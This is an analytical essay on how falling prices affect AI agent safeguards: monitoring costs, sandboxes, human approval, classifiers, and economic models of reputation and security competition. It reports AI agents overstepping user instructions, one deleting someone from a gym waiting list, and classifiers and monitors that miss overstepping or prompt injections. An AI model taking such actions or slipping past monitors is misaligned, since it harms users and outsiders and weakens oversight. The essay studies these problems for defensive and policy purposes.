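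OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents after they act. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. If investigating each alert takes an hour at $60, and the system covered 20 million sessions, staff time costs 0.3 cents per session, not counting the computing time needed to read the sessions.

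### Paying for a person's minutes

Suppose a business has someone check one agent task in 50. Each check takes a minute and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a check costs $1. Review then adds an average of 2 cents to the cost of each task, which is 2 percent of the price of a $1 task and 33 percent of the price of a 6-cent task. To keep review at 2 percent of the lower price, the business could check only one task in 833.

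Lower prices could also free up money for review. A business that used to spend $1.02 on each task, including review, can now buy the task for 6 cents and, for the same total, have a person check 96 percent of tasks. But many businesses will use the savings to run more tasks. A budget of $10,000 a day that used to buy 10,000 tasks now buys about 167,000. If reviewers check one task in fifty, their work grows from 200 minutes a day to more than 55 hours, enough for seven full-time reviewers.

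One minute is also optimistic for difficult work. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher recalled dismissing a comment from an automated code reviewer, then discovering after an hour of investigation that the comment was right. At $60 an hour, that investigation would cost as much as a thousand 6-cent tasks. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that AI tools helped double the company's lines of code per developer in a year, while the share of changes that received a timely review fell.

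Approval prompts look much cheaper, because people can answer them in seconds. In OpenAI's example, 10,000 actions produce 720 requests. Answering them would take a person an hour and cost $60 at five seconds each, or twelve hours and $720 at a minute each. A deployer therefore saves roughly $660 per 10,000 actions when its staff answer requests without reading them.

Most users seem to stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them. The high rate could just mean that most actions are safe, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they can be critical when a decision seems worth their time.

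Anthropic tested human review by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a live database might do better. Even so, human review is poor value if it costs $60 per 10,000 actions and misses most dangerous commands.

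### Does an automated check replace the person?

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

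The classifier has a harder time matching a careful reviewer. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A developer knows whether a request to "clean up" a proposed change includes permission to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier has to guess from the conversation. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

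The error rate can be much higher when instructions are vague. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. Real work contains fewer such cases, so the figure is a poor guide to the average session, but it shows that a person is still needed when instructions are ambiguous.

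OpenAI's results are similar. On artificial test cases, Auto-review caught 99.3 percent of prompt injections of the main kinds but only 90.3 percent of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review cannot see actions inside the sandbox and should not count as protection against a model that hides its intentions. When Codex operates other applications on a user's computer, OpenAI still asks the user to approve access to each one.

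Reviewing finished work requires even more knowledge. Meta's automated reviewer, RADAR, examined more than 535,000 code changes and approved 331,000 for release. Those changes caused problems at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But RADAR sorts changes by risk, so the ones it approved were probably safer to begin with. In another study, summarized by Vaughan (2026), no combination of human and AI reviewers beat people alone on both speed and quality. Signs of poor design remained in 69 to 76 percent of reviews by people alone and in 78 to 94 percent of those involving AI.

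An automated check can therefore replace a person who clicks "approve" out of habit, and do the job better, but it only approximates the judgment of someone who understands the business, like the developer who knew that the online shop owed sales tax.

A deployer can't tell from approval rates how well its reviewers work. Auto-review approves about 99 percent of requests, slightly more than Claude Code's users do, yet it catches most of the dangerous ones in tests. To measure how well its own reviewers work, a deployer has to mix harmless fake requests in with the real ones, as Anthropic did.

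### Delays and interruptions

Safeguards also take time, and vendors compete on speed and convenience as well as price. Sandboxing usually adds little delay. *Airlock* (2026) measured a system that adds isolation and access controls to an existing agent, and found that the average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, or 7 percent longer. Local computing time rose by 33 percent, but the agent spent most of the task waiting for the model, so the delay will be more noticeable if models get faster.

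In the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time. But NodeOps reports a median start-up time of 0.34 seconds for its sandbox, which ranked first of 27 in a public benchmark. Much of the start-up time in the coding tasks therefore probably comes from loading the project and the agent's software, which an agent without a sandbox would also have to load.

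Wrong refusals are more annoying. The first Constitutional Classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, and the second version refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, or one request in 2,000. Agents take so many actions that even a low error rate adds up. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of safe actions, so a session with 100 safe actions has a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block. Claude Code tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it try another approach. It prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

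In auto mode, Anthropic accepted weaker protection in exchange for fewer interruptions. The first stage of the auto mode classifier, used alone, would miss 6.6 percent of real cases of overstepping and wrongly block 8.5 percent of safe actions. Adding the second stage cuts wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. A vendor that feared losing customers to a rival with fewer interruptions could go further in the same direction without spending less on monitoring.

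But users may turn off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated Codex users doing the same, or writing rules so broad that almost any command can run outside the sandbox. Auto-review interrupts users about 200 times less often than manual approval does, so they have much less reason to turn it off. Business teams that use auto mode also complete about 25 percent more pull requests, though this may be because keen users adopted it first. In this case, companies that compete on convenience have a reason to offer the better safeguard.

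### Which safeguard falling prices squeeze most

The table compares the main costs with the prices of a $1 task and a 6-cent task. The last row assumes that computing makes up 60 percent of the price for both tasks.

| Safeguard | Cost per task | Share of $1 | Share of 6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five checks against a fixed rule | 0.0125 cents | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Model scores one conversation | 0.31 cents | 0.3% | 5% |
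| AWS sandbox, ten minutes | 0.67 cents | 0.7% | 11% |
| One-minute human check of one task in fifty | 2 cents | 2% | 33% |
| OpenAI container, one session | 3 cents | 3% | 50% |
| Classifier that adds 1% to computing | 0.6 cents, falling to 0.036 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

When prices fall because computing gets cheaper, the classifier in the last row keeps its share because its cost falls too. If a model provider instead cuts its price from $1 to 80 cents by accepting a lower margin, the task still takes 60 cents of computing and the classifier still costs 0.6 cents. The provider can easily pay that from the 20 cents it has left. The first Constitutional Classifiers, at 23.7 percent of the computing cost, would have taken 14 of the 20 cents. Providers are therefore more likely to keep cheaper monitors when they compete on price. Agent vendors that pay for their monitors by the token are in an even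 better position, because their monitoring costs fall with the provider's price even when the cut comes out of the provider's margin.

Sandbox costs are harder to reduce, and the OpenAI container is the largest expense in a 6-cent task. But a vendor can run several tasks in one container, switch to a provider that bills by the second, or run the sandbox on the user's own machine and pay no rent.

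Human review is the safeguard most exposed to cost-cutting. A deployer can hire cheaper reviewers, but someone on a lower wage who doesn't know the business may do no better than a classifier. It can also give reviewers less time per task, but they then tend to click "approve" without really checking. The remaining way to save is to review fewer tasks, which a deployer can do without changing its software or telling the vendor.

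Reviewing fewer tasks can let a serious mistake go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose an agent makes the same serious mistake in one task in a thousand, and a reviewer always recognizes it. If the business checks one task in fifty, the reviewer will find the mistake after about 50,000 tasks on average. If it checks one in 833, the rate that keeps review at 2 percent of a 6-cent price, finding the mistake will take about 833,000 tasks on average, and by then the agent will have made it more than 800 times.

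## Why buyers' ability to see safeguards matters: quality, reputation and margins

A vendor whose margin shrinks has to cut costs somewhere, and safeguards are a tempting place to cut if customers won't notice. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with products such as used cars and washing machines. Their models show when a seller will maintain quality that buyers can't check, and how much margin it needs to do so.

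### When buyers can see the safeguards

In 1975, Michael Spence analysed a simple case in which a single seller charges everyone the same price and buyers know exactly how good the product is. If the seller improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to not buying. Keener buyers may value the improvement far more, but the seller earns nothing extra from that.

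Suppose monitoring costs an agent vendor 2 cents per task. The monitoring is worth 10 cents per task to a hospital, 3 cents to an online shop and 1 cent to a hobbyist. If the hobbyist is the marginal buyer, the vendor can add only 1 cent to its price without losing a customer, so it leaves monitoring out. Yet monitoring one task for each of the three buyers would cost 6 cents and be worth 14 cents to them in total.

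The vendor can also provide too much monitoring. Suppose the hospital is the marginal buyer and values monitoring at 4 cents, while the other two customers value it at half a cent each but like the agent enough to pay 4 cents more. The vendor adds monitoring and raises its price, and the three customers together get protection that is worth 5 cents to them but costs 6 cents to provide. Market power alone therefore doesn't determine whether quality will be too low or too high.

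Price cuts can change who the marginal buyer is. If the new customers they attract care little about monitoring, the vendor has a reason to drop it from the basic product even when its margin is healthy. Selling monitoring separately, as GitHub does with cloud sandboxes, avoids this problem because a hospital can buy it without hobbyists having to pay for it. When a regulator fixes the price, as happens with hospital care in some health systems, rivals can attract buyers only with quality.

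Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, argues that such models described buyers' preferences incompletely. For agents, the models' larger limitation is their assumption that buyers know the quality of what they buy.

### When good and bad sell at the same price

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers would value each car at 50% more than its owner does if they knew its quality. Every sale could then benefit both sides. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. A lower price drives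 out more of the better cars, which again reduces what buyers will pay, so in this example no car sells at any price.

Hidden quality creates similar pressure in the markets for cars and agents, although a car's owner can't choose its quality and an agent vendor can choose how much to spend on safeguards. Suppose a careful vendor's costs are 80 cents per task and a rival's are 70 cents because it has stopped monitoring. If buyers can't see the difference, the rival can charge 75 cents and make a profit, while the careful vendor would lose 5 cents per task at that price. The careful vendor must then stop monitoring too, find other savings or leave the market.

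Sales of agents are growing, so hidden quality has not destroyed this market, partly because buyers can see much of what they pay for. The online shop's developer knows whether the agent fixed the tax bug, how long it took and what it cost. Akerlof's problem applies to the parts the developer can't see, such as monitoring on the vendor's servers. A vendor can cut back on those parts to offer a faster, cheaper agent.

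Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by not buying from the company again. But losing a customer hurts a company only if it was making money from that customer.

### The margin that keeps a vendor honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assume that buyers discover poor quality as soon as they use a product, tell one another immediately and never return to a seller that cheated them. Even under these ideal conditions, sellers cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good quality, because they can make a one-off gain and have no future profits to lose. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for any quality they can't check in advance. Good quality survives only if the price is far enough above cost that sellers would lose more in future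 profits than they would gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay to keep the seller honest.

Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high-quality products must sell for more than they cost to produce. In the working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, this premium equals the interest rate multiplied by the difference in cost between the promised quality and the lowest quality the seller can get away with. The premium must be larger if buyers sometimes fail to notice poor quality, and Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something hard to judge even after purchase.

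The same reasoning gives a condition for an agent vendor that handles a steady number of tasks:

- *s* is the safeguard cost the vendor saves on each task by skimping.
- *m* is its margin per task if it is honest.
- *r* is its discount rate per month, the return it could earn on money elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance per month that customers discover the skimping and all leave.

Skimping for a month saves *s* on each task. It also puts the vendor's future business at risk. A margin of *m* every month from now on is worth *m/r* today, so a chance *q* of losing it costs *q* × *m/r* on average. Honesty pays if that expected loss is at least as large as the saving, which means that

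*m* ≥ (*r/q*) × *s*.

Suppose a hypothetical vendor saves 2 cents per task by skimping on safeguards, its discount rate is 1 percent a month, and the chance of discovery is 0.5 percent a month. Skimping is then profitable unless the vendor earns a margin of at least 4 cents per task without it. At a million tasks a month, skimping saves $20,000 a month. A 4-cent margin earns $40,000 a month, which makes the future business worth $4 million. A 0.5 percent chance of losing that business each month is an expected loss of $20,000, which equals the saving.

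The required margin is twice the saving because discovery is slow. With a 0.5 percent chance of discovery each month, a vendor that skimped continuously would go undiscovered for an average of 200 months, almost 17 years. The condition also assumes that discovery ends the business. If discovery drives away only a quarter of the customers, the vendor needs a margin of 16 cents.

### What a price war changes

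Suppose a rival cuts its price and the vendor follows, permanently reducing the vendor's margin from 4 cents to 1 cent. Its future business is now worth $1 million instead of $4 million. The expected loss from skimping falls to $5,000 a month, but skimping still saves $20,000. The table shows this case and two changes that would restore the incentive to be honest.

| | Saving from skimping | Monthly chance of discovery | Margin needed | Actual margin | Does honesty pay? |
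|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price war | 2 cents | 0.5% | 4 cents | 4 cents | Just |
| After the price war | 2 cents | 0.5% | 4 cents | 1 cent | No |
| After, with cheaper safeguards | 0.5 cents | 0.5% | 1 cent | 1 cent | Just |
| After, with failures easier to trace | 2 cents | 2% | 1 cent | 1 cent | Just |

Cheaper safeguards help because a vendor saves less by skimping on them. If the cost of a 2-cent safeguard fell to a fortieth of its current level, as the cost of Anthropic's classifiers did, a margin of a tenth of a cent would be enough. Better tracing helps because it makes discovery more likely. For example, session logs that customers keep themselves make it harder for a vendor to hide what its agent did. A legal minimum, like a cheaper safeguard, reduces the savings from skimping. If the law requires half of the protection and the vendor obeys it, the vendor can save only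 1 cent by skimping and needs a margin of 2 cents. Shapiro points out that minimum standards also hurt some buyers by removing the cheaper product they would prefer.

The condition doesn't include the price of a task, so if falling costs lower the price but the margin stays at 4 cents, the incentive doesn't change. But a vendor that keeps the same percentage margin will earn fewer cents per task as its costs fall. A 20 percent margin is 20 cents on a $1 task but only 1.2 cents on a 6-cent task, which is no longer enough if the safeguard still costs 2 cents. Cheaper computing can therefore weaken the incentive without a price war, unless the safeguard gets cheaper too.

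Expected future sales matter more than this month's margin. Klein and Leffler note that a seller whose sales are growing can stay honest on a smaller premium because it has more future business to protect. In the example, growth of 0.5 percent a month halves the required margin to about 2 cents. Many agent vendors expect to grow much faster than that, so they have a strong reason to guard their reputations even while margins are thin.

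New sellers may start at a loss. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer must sell at the price of a minimum-quality product until buyers learn that its product is better, and it recovers the loss later through the premium. An agent vendor that loses money on an introductory price may therefore be investing in its reputation, but it can recover that loss only if buyers eventually notice good quality. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, stresses that reputation works imperfectly because the reward for quality arrives late.

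The incentive disappears if everyone knows when a company will close. It has no reason to be honest in its last month, so buyers won't trust it then. That leaves it no reputation to protect in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Klein and Leffler find that reputation can still work if the closing date is uncertain, but the company then needs a higher margin. If the example vendor has a 2 percent chance each month of closing for unrelated reasons, it needs a margin of about 12 cents. A start-up that a price war has left short of money is in roughly this position.

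Large companies have more to lose. Klein and Leffler's premium can include the return on spending that a company could not recover by selling its assets, such as advertising. A model provider can likewise recover the cost of training a model only through continued sales. Customers who feel cheated by a company's agent may also stop buying its other products. If each agent task brings in 3 cents of profit from those products, which the company would also lose, a 1-cent margin on the agent itself is enough to deter it from cutting safeguards.

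### Can the margin survive competition?

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that competition can eliminate the price premium that Klein and Leffler rely on. A seller that cheats on quality gains the cost it saves and loses future profits, and its current price affects neither. So a seller that expects good margins later can cut its price today and still be believed when it promises good quality.

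Suppose the example vendor cuts its price by 3 cents for one month. If it wins no customers, it loses $30,000. But permanently gaining about 7,500 tasks a month, less than 1 percent of its business, would make up for that, because each would earn 4 cents every month afterwards. Every rival has the same incentive, so the 4-cent margin can't last. Kranton concludes that no stable outcome with high quality exists if the price cut wins enough lasting customers and doesn't make the seller's market share more erratic.

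Sellers could protect the margin by punishing any rival that cuts its price. Kranton describes medieval guilds that banned tricks such as adding flour to lard and limited who could enter the trade. Modern competition law restricts such arrangements. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe construction. Courts would probably also reject a safety defence from American agent vendors that agreed to keep prices up.

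Kranton found little evidence on how competition affects quality in practice, and that evidence was mixed. A 1990 study by Rose linked higher profits at US airlines to better safety, especially among small carriers. But Domberger and Sherr found in 1989 that competition in routine British legal work lowered prices and left customers more satisfied.

Hörner, in *Reputation and Competition* (2002), reaches the more hopeful conclusion that competition keeps companies working hard, because it makes customers' threat to leave credible. After years of good results, a monopolist's customers are so sure of its quality that they blame any failure on bad luck, so the monopolist can stop trying because failures no longer hurt it. When rivals exist, a disappointed customer can switch to a company that is just as well regarded and hasn't failed.

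Hörner's sellers also need a margin, which in the long run equals the cost of effort times the interest rate, divided by a measure of how visibly effort affects results. Suppose an agent vendor gets through 99.9 percent of months without a visible failure if it pays for safeguards, and 99.4 percent if it doesn't. With the same 2-cent saving from skipping safeguards and a 1 percent interest rate, the required margin is again 4 cents.

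The two models differ in how buyers respond to a price cut. Hörner's buyers assume that a company charging less than the going rate has stopped putting in effort, so undercutting attracts nobody. Kranton's buyers accept the lower price if they can see that the company still has future business worth protecting. Buyers of AI models seem closer to Kranton's, as Willison's same-day switch to Luna suggests. Switching for a lower price is sensible in a market where costs really are falling, but it means a vendor can fund a price cut by weakening its safeguards without fearing that the low price will make buyers suspicious.

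### Easy switching and rare failures

Hörner's argument relies on customers' threat to leave, which works only if they can. A developer who buys a model by the token can switch easily, but a business that has connected an agent to its customer records and decided which actions need approval would have to redo much of that work. When switching is difficult, customers put up with some failures, and Hörner's argument no longer holds.

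Easy switching also makes a vendor's workload less predictable, which in Kranton's model raises the margin it needs. If a price cut or a rival's outage doubles the vendor's tasks for one month, skimping that month saves $40,000 instead of $20,000, while the value of future business stays the same. The vendor now needs a margin of 8 cents to stay honest. Klein and Leffler similarly expect reputation to work poorly where a seller that cheats can expand cheaply, and an agent vendor that rents its computing power can take on much more work quickly.

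On the other hand, vendors gain less by cutting prices to win customers who switch easily. The ruinous competition Kranton describes is more likely among vendors of business agents, because one good offer can win a customer for years. Those customers would also find it hardest to leave after a failure.

One advantage agents have over the products in the older models is that customers can buy their services more often. A business can buy thousands of agent tasks in a day, while someone who buys a washing machine may not buy another for ten years. Klein and Leffler agree with Shapiro that frequent purchases make reputation more effective, because a cheated customer can respond sooner.

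Customers have to notice the difference in protection, but serious failures are so rare that even a large difference hardly shows in the results. Suppose a vendor has a serious visible failure in 0.01 percent of months with safeguards and 0.05 percent without them. The safeguards prevent four out of five failures, but Hörner's formula now requires a margin of 50 cents per task, which is half the price of a $1 task and far more than the price of a 6-cent one.

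Customers who notice a failure may still blame the wrong company. If an agent deletes the online shop's order records, the cause could be the model, the vendor's monitoring or the permissions the shop granted. If the vendor can shift the blame half the time, its chance of losing the business halves and the margin it needs doubles. Hörner warns that competition alone is unlikely to help when buyers have poor information and sellers find quality costly to control. For agents, reputation therefore protects sandboxes, which customers can test, better than it protects monitoring, which they never see.

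### Harm to people who are not customers

In these models, vendors are punished only by losing customers. The person whom an AI assistant removed from a gym waiting list was not the vendor's customer and so could not stop buying, and the assistant's user had no reason to stop.

Suppose a safeguard protects only outsiders, and only one failure in ten troubles the vendor's customers enough to make them leave. In the original example, the monthly chance of losing the business then falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, and the required margin rises from 4 cents to 40. If customers never leave over such failures, no margin is large enough.

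Making the safeguard visible would solve a problem of hidden quality, but it doesn't solve this one. A buyer who sees that an agent pushes ahead of other people may even prefer it. Outsiders have some protection when the buyer depends on them. An online shop will care if its agent leaks shoppers' addresses, because the shoppers can go elsewhere, and the shop may then drop the vendor. But if the agent damages a website while comparing suppliers' prices, the website's owner has no such influence. A larger margin for the vendor wouldn't help that owner, because the vendor doesn't risk losing any of it by causing the damage.

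## What formal models predict for security and AI safety spending

In the reputation models, a seller either delivers the quality it promised or cheats. Other economic models let companies choose any level of protection and show how competition changes it. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) applies this approach to companies that hackers attack, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies it to companies that build products on another firm's AI model. Together, the two models show that protection can weaken, stay the same or improve when prices fall, depending on why prices fell.

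### Why companies hold back on security

De Cornière and Taylor start with two firms competing for a fixed number of buyers. The products differ a little, and each buyer prefers one of them, some strongly and some barely. Events then follow in four steps:

1. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security. Its rival and the informed buyers see the result.
2. The firms set their prices.
3. Each buyer picks a firm.
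4. Hackers look at each firm's security and number of customers, then decide whether to attack.

Hackers prefer large targets because one successful attack can expose all of a firm's customers. Security is the share of its vulnerabilities that a firm fixes, and fixing all of them costs four times as much as fixing half. In equilibrium, when neither firm can gain by changing its own choice, each fixes the share

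*h*(4Δ − *L*µ) / (6*k* + *h*(4Δ − *L*µ)).

The efficient share, which gives firms and buyers together the lowest total cost of attacks and security, is

*h*(*L* + 2Δ) / (2*k* + *h*(*L* + 2Δ)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *h* is what a hacker gains, per customer of the firm, from a successful attack.
- Δ is the damage a successful attack does to the firm, including harm to its reputation.
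- *L* is the loss to each of the firm's customers.
- µ is the share of buyers who can judge security and take it into account.
- *k* measures how expensive security is.

If *h*, *L*, Δ and *k* all equal 1 and half the buyers are informed, the firms fix 37 percent of their vulnerabilities, while the efficient share is 60 percent. They suffer about two and a half times as many successful attacks as they would at the efficient level. This gap is larger than the gap in fixes because strong security discourages hackers and also stops more of those who try.

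The shortfall arises partly because the firms ignore customers' losses. Even if customers lost nothing (*L* = 0), the firms would fix only 40 percent, while the efficient share would be 50 percent. De Cornière and Taylor attribute the rest of the shortfall to security's effect on prices.

Each new customer makes a firm a more attractive target for hackers and so raises the damage it can expect. A firm with strong security expects less damage per customer, so it can charge less, and its rival has to respond. Strong security also makes price cuts more effective. Informed buyers hesitate to join a growing firm because growth attracts hackers, and strong security removes much of that hesitation. Both firms can foresee that better security would lead to lower prices, so they invest less in it.

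Firms here keep their security weak to keep prices high. This differs from the usual worry about price competition, which is that low prices leave too little money for safeguards.

### Closer rivals and more rivals

In the basic model, stronger price competition does not reduce security. Suppose the two products become more alike, so that buyers' preferences for one over the other are half as strong. With the numbers above, the price falls from 1.60 to 1.10 and each firm's profit drops by 47 percent, yet both firms still fix 37 percent of their vulnerabilities. Buyers now move more readily to the safer firm, but each buyer brings in less money, and these two effects on the incentive to invest in security cancel exactly.

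In this case, prices fall because margins shrink, but safeguards do not change. The exact balance between the two opposing effects depends on how de Cornière and Taylor describe buyers' preferences, so a real market is unlikely to match it precisely. The effects themselves don't depend on that detail, though, and anyone who argues that thin margins must weaken security has to explain why the second effect outweighs the first.

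The result no longer holds when the products are almost identical. In the example, this happens once preferences fall to about 15 percent of their original strength. One firm then invests more than the other, charges less and wins more customers. Hackers still breach it more often than its less secure rival because it is a much bigger target.

Adding firms has a less consistent effect. In the example, a single firm serving the whole market would fix 80 percent of its vulnerabilities, which is efficient for a firm with twice as many customers to protect. It has no rival that might respond by cutting prices, and it can charge buyers for the protection they get. When a second firm enters, both have a reason to invest less in security, which drops below the efficient level. A third firm weakens that reason because each firm's security then has less influence on its rivals' prices. With three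 firms, de Cornière and Taylor find that buyers are best protected when the firms are of equal size, and less protected when one or two dominate.

The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to security. A monopoly and a market with many sellers can both protect buyers better than a market with two.

### Informed buyers and free products

The reputation models suggest that sellers take care of whatever buyers can check. In de Cornière and Taylor's basic model, however, security gets worse when more buyers can judge it. The table uses the numbers from the example and changes only the share of buyers who can judge security.

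| Informed buyers | Vulnerabilities fixed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.36 |
| Half | 37% | 1.60 |
| All | 33% | 1.89 |

Informed buyers avoid large targets. The more of them there are, the more a firm's weak security discourages price cuts, and the more both firms would lose by fixing it. Uninformed buyers also pay the higher price and get the weaker protection. Larger losses for customers have a similar effect. If each customer loses 2 instead of 1 in a breach, the efficient share rises from 60 to 67 percent, but the firms reduce theirs from 37 to 33 percent.

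This happens because the number of buyers is fixed, so one firm can grow only at the other's expense. De Cornière and Taylor also examine a market in which each firm can attract people who would otherwise buy nothing. If these people make up enough of a firm's potential customers, security improves as more buyers become informed, because good security attracts new customers. The firms still invest too little, but better information reduces the shortfall.

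Ordinary quality, such as a product's speed or accuracy, doesn't depend on hackers, so improving it doesn't make price cuts more effective. In a version of the model with ordinary quality in place of security, firms provide a level of µ/3*k*, where µ is the share of informed buyers, while the efficient level is 1/2*k*. With *k* = 1, quality rises from 0.17 to 0.33 when the share of informed buyers goes from half to all, but remains below the efficient 0.50.

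Firms that don't charge their users can spend too much on security. A firm funded by advertising, for instance, has no price to cut, so security becomes one of the few ways to win informed users from a rival. In the example, such firms exceed the efficient level of security once each user brings in more than about 2.3 in revenue. If the products become more alike and users' preferences between them become half as strong, the threshold falls to about 1.3, so tougher competition here increases security. An agent offered for free, whose vendor profits from its users in some other way, is closer to this case than an agent sold by the task.

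Users can also protect themselves, for example by encrypting their data or keeping the most sensitive files elsewhere. De Cornière and Taylor find that users do less to protect themselves when the firm invests more in security. Similarly, a deployer that trusts a vendor's monitoring may stop reading the logs, in which case some of the vendor's investment replaces the deployer's own precautions instead of adding to them.

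### Two price falls with opposite effects

Tsoy's model adds a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use the model for customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

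The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Each firm can add its own safety training, using data from its business, before deciding how much to sell. Safety investment, whether by the provider or a firm, is the amount of training data used, and accidents become steadily rarer as that amount grows.

A firm adds data until its product has reached a target, *k_m*:

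*k_m* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

*A* = 2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))*Mq** / ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)))

*q** = (1 − *a* − *w*) / (2 + *γ*(*m* − 1))

Several letters have new meanings here:

- *b* is the extra cost per sale from accidents that training could prevent, *β* is how quickly more data reduces it, and *λ* is the cost of each piece of data.
- *A* is how strongly a firm's profit responds to its cost per sale.
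- *m* is the number of firms, *γ* is how similar their products are (from 0 to 1), and *M* is the size of the market.
- *q** is how much each firm sells, relative to the size of the market.
- *a* is the firm's own cost per sale with a perfectly trained model, and *w* is the provider's cost of running the model for that sale.

According to the formula for *k_m*, a firm invests more when accidents are expensive, data is cheap and its profit depends heavily on its costs. That last factor, *A*, grows with the firm's sales. A firm that sells twice as much gains twice as much from preventing one accident in every thousand sales, but the training costs the same.

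The table shows two ways the price can fall, with product similarity at 0.5 and *β* at 1. In the second column of figures, two more firms enter the market. In the last column, the number of firms stays the same but the combined cost *a* + *w* drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The prices leave out the provider's markup and the cost of accidents, which Tsoy assumes are both small. The last three rows set the starting point at 100.

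| | Two firms, cost 0.5 | Four firms, cost 0.5 | Two firms, cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Sales per firm | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Safety data behind each product | 100 | 87 | 110 |
| Preventable accidents per sale | 100 | 114 | 91 |
| Preventable accidents in total | 100 | 163 | 110 |

The effect of a lower price on safety depends on why the price fell. When new firms push it down, each product has about 12 percent less safety data behind it, because each firm has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training. When lower costs push the price down to almost the same level, each firm sells more and increases its safety data by almost 10 percent.

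Total accidents rise in both cases because people buy more at the lower price. They rise by 63 percent after new firms enter and by only 10 percent after costs fall.

Spending figures would be a misleading measure of safety here. If the firms do all the safety training themselves, the industry spends 75 percent more with four firms than with two, and 22 percent more per sale, although every product is less safe. Each of the four firms pays for its own training, and none benefits from the others' data.

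Market growth has the opposite effect. If the market grew by 31 percent while the two new firms entered, each existing firm would have as much safety data as it had before.

Product similarity has a small effect on safety data. With two firms, safety data falls by about 8 percent as the products go from completely different to two-thirds similar, then recovers slightly as they become identical. Similar products reduce what each firm earns, but also make it easier for a firm with lower accident costs to take customers from its rival. De Cornière and Taylor's example contains the same two opposing effects.

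### Too much for the industry, too little from the provider

Tsoy concludes that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Because he uses that benchmark, his result doesn't contradict the table. A firm that prevents accidents lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are offset by the rivals' losses.

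Each firm uses about 15 percent more safety data than would maximise industry profit when there are two firms, and 41 percent more when there are four. The excess grows even though each firm invests less, because the level that maximises industry profit falls further.

The safety level that maximises industry profit is a low standard because it ignores what buyers gain. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises the combined benefit to firms and buyers. In the example, two firms fall about 13 percent short of that level, four firms fall about 6 percent short, and firms exceed it only when there are more than seven. This standard still excludes harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. If training could prevent most of that harm, the best level would be higher.

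The provider's training improves every firm's product at once, which makes it the most efficient place to invest, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it captures half the gain in each negotiation, and quadrupling its general-purpose data only doubles the benefit to the firms, then under subscription fees it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would all be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but each one negotiates alone.

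As long as the firms add their own data, they make up for the provider's shortfall and the products are just as safe, but every firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. With many firms in the market, the provider can find it worthwhile to do so much of this work that the firms add no data. More firms entering then improves safety, because the provider spreads the cost of its training over more customers. So in Tsoy's model, as in de Cornière and Taylor's, more competitors may or may not improve protection.

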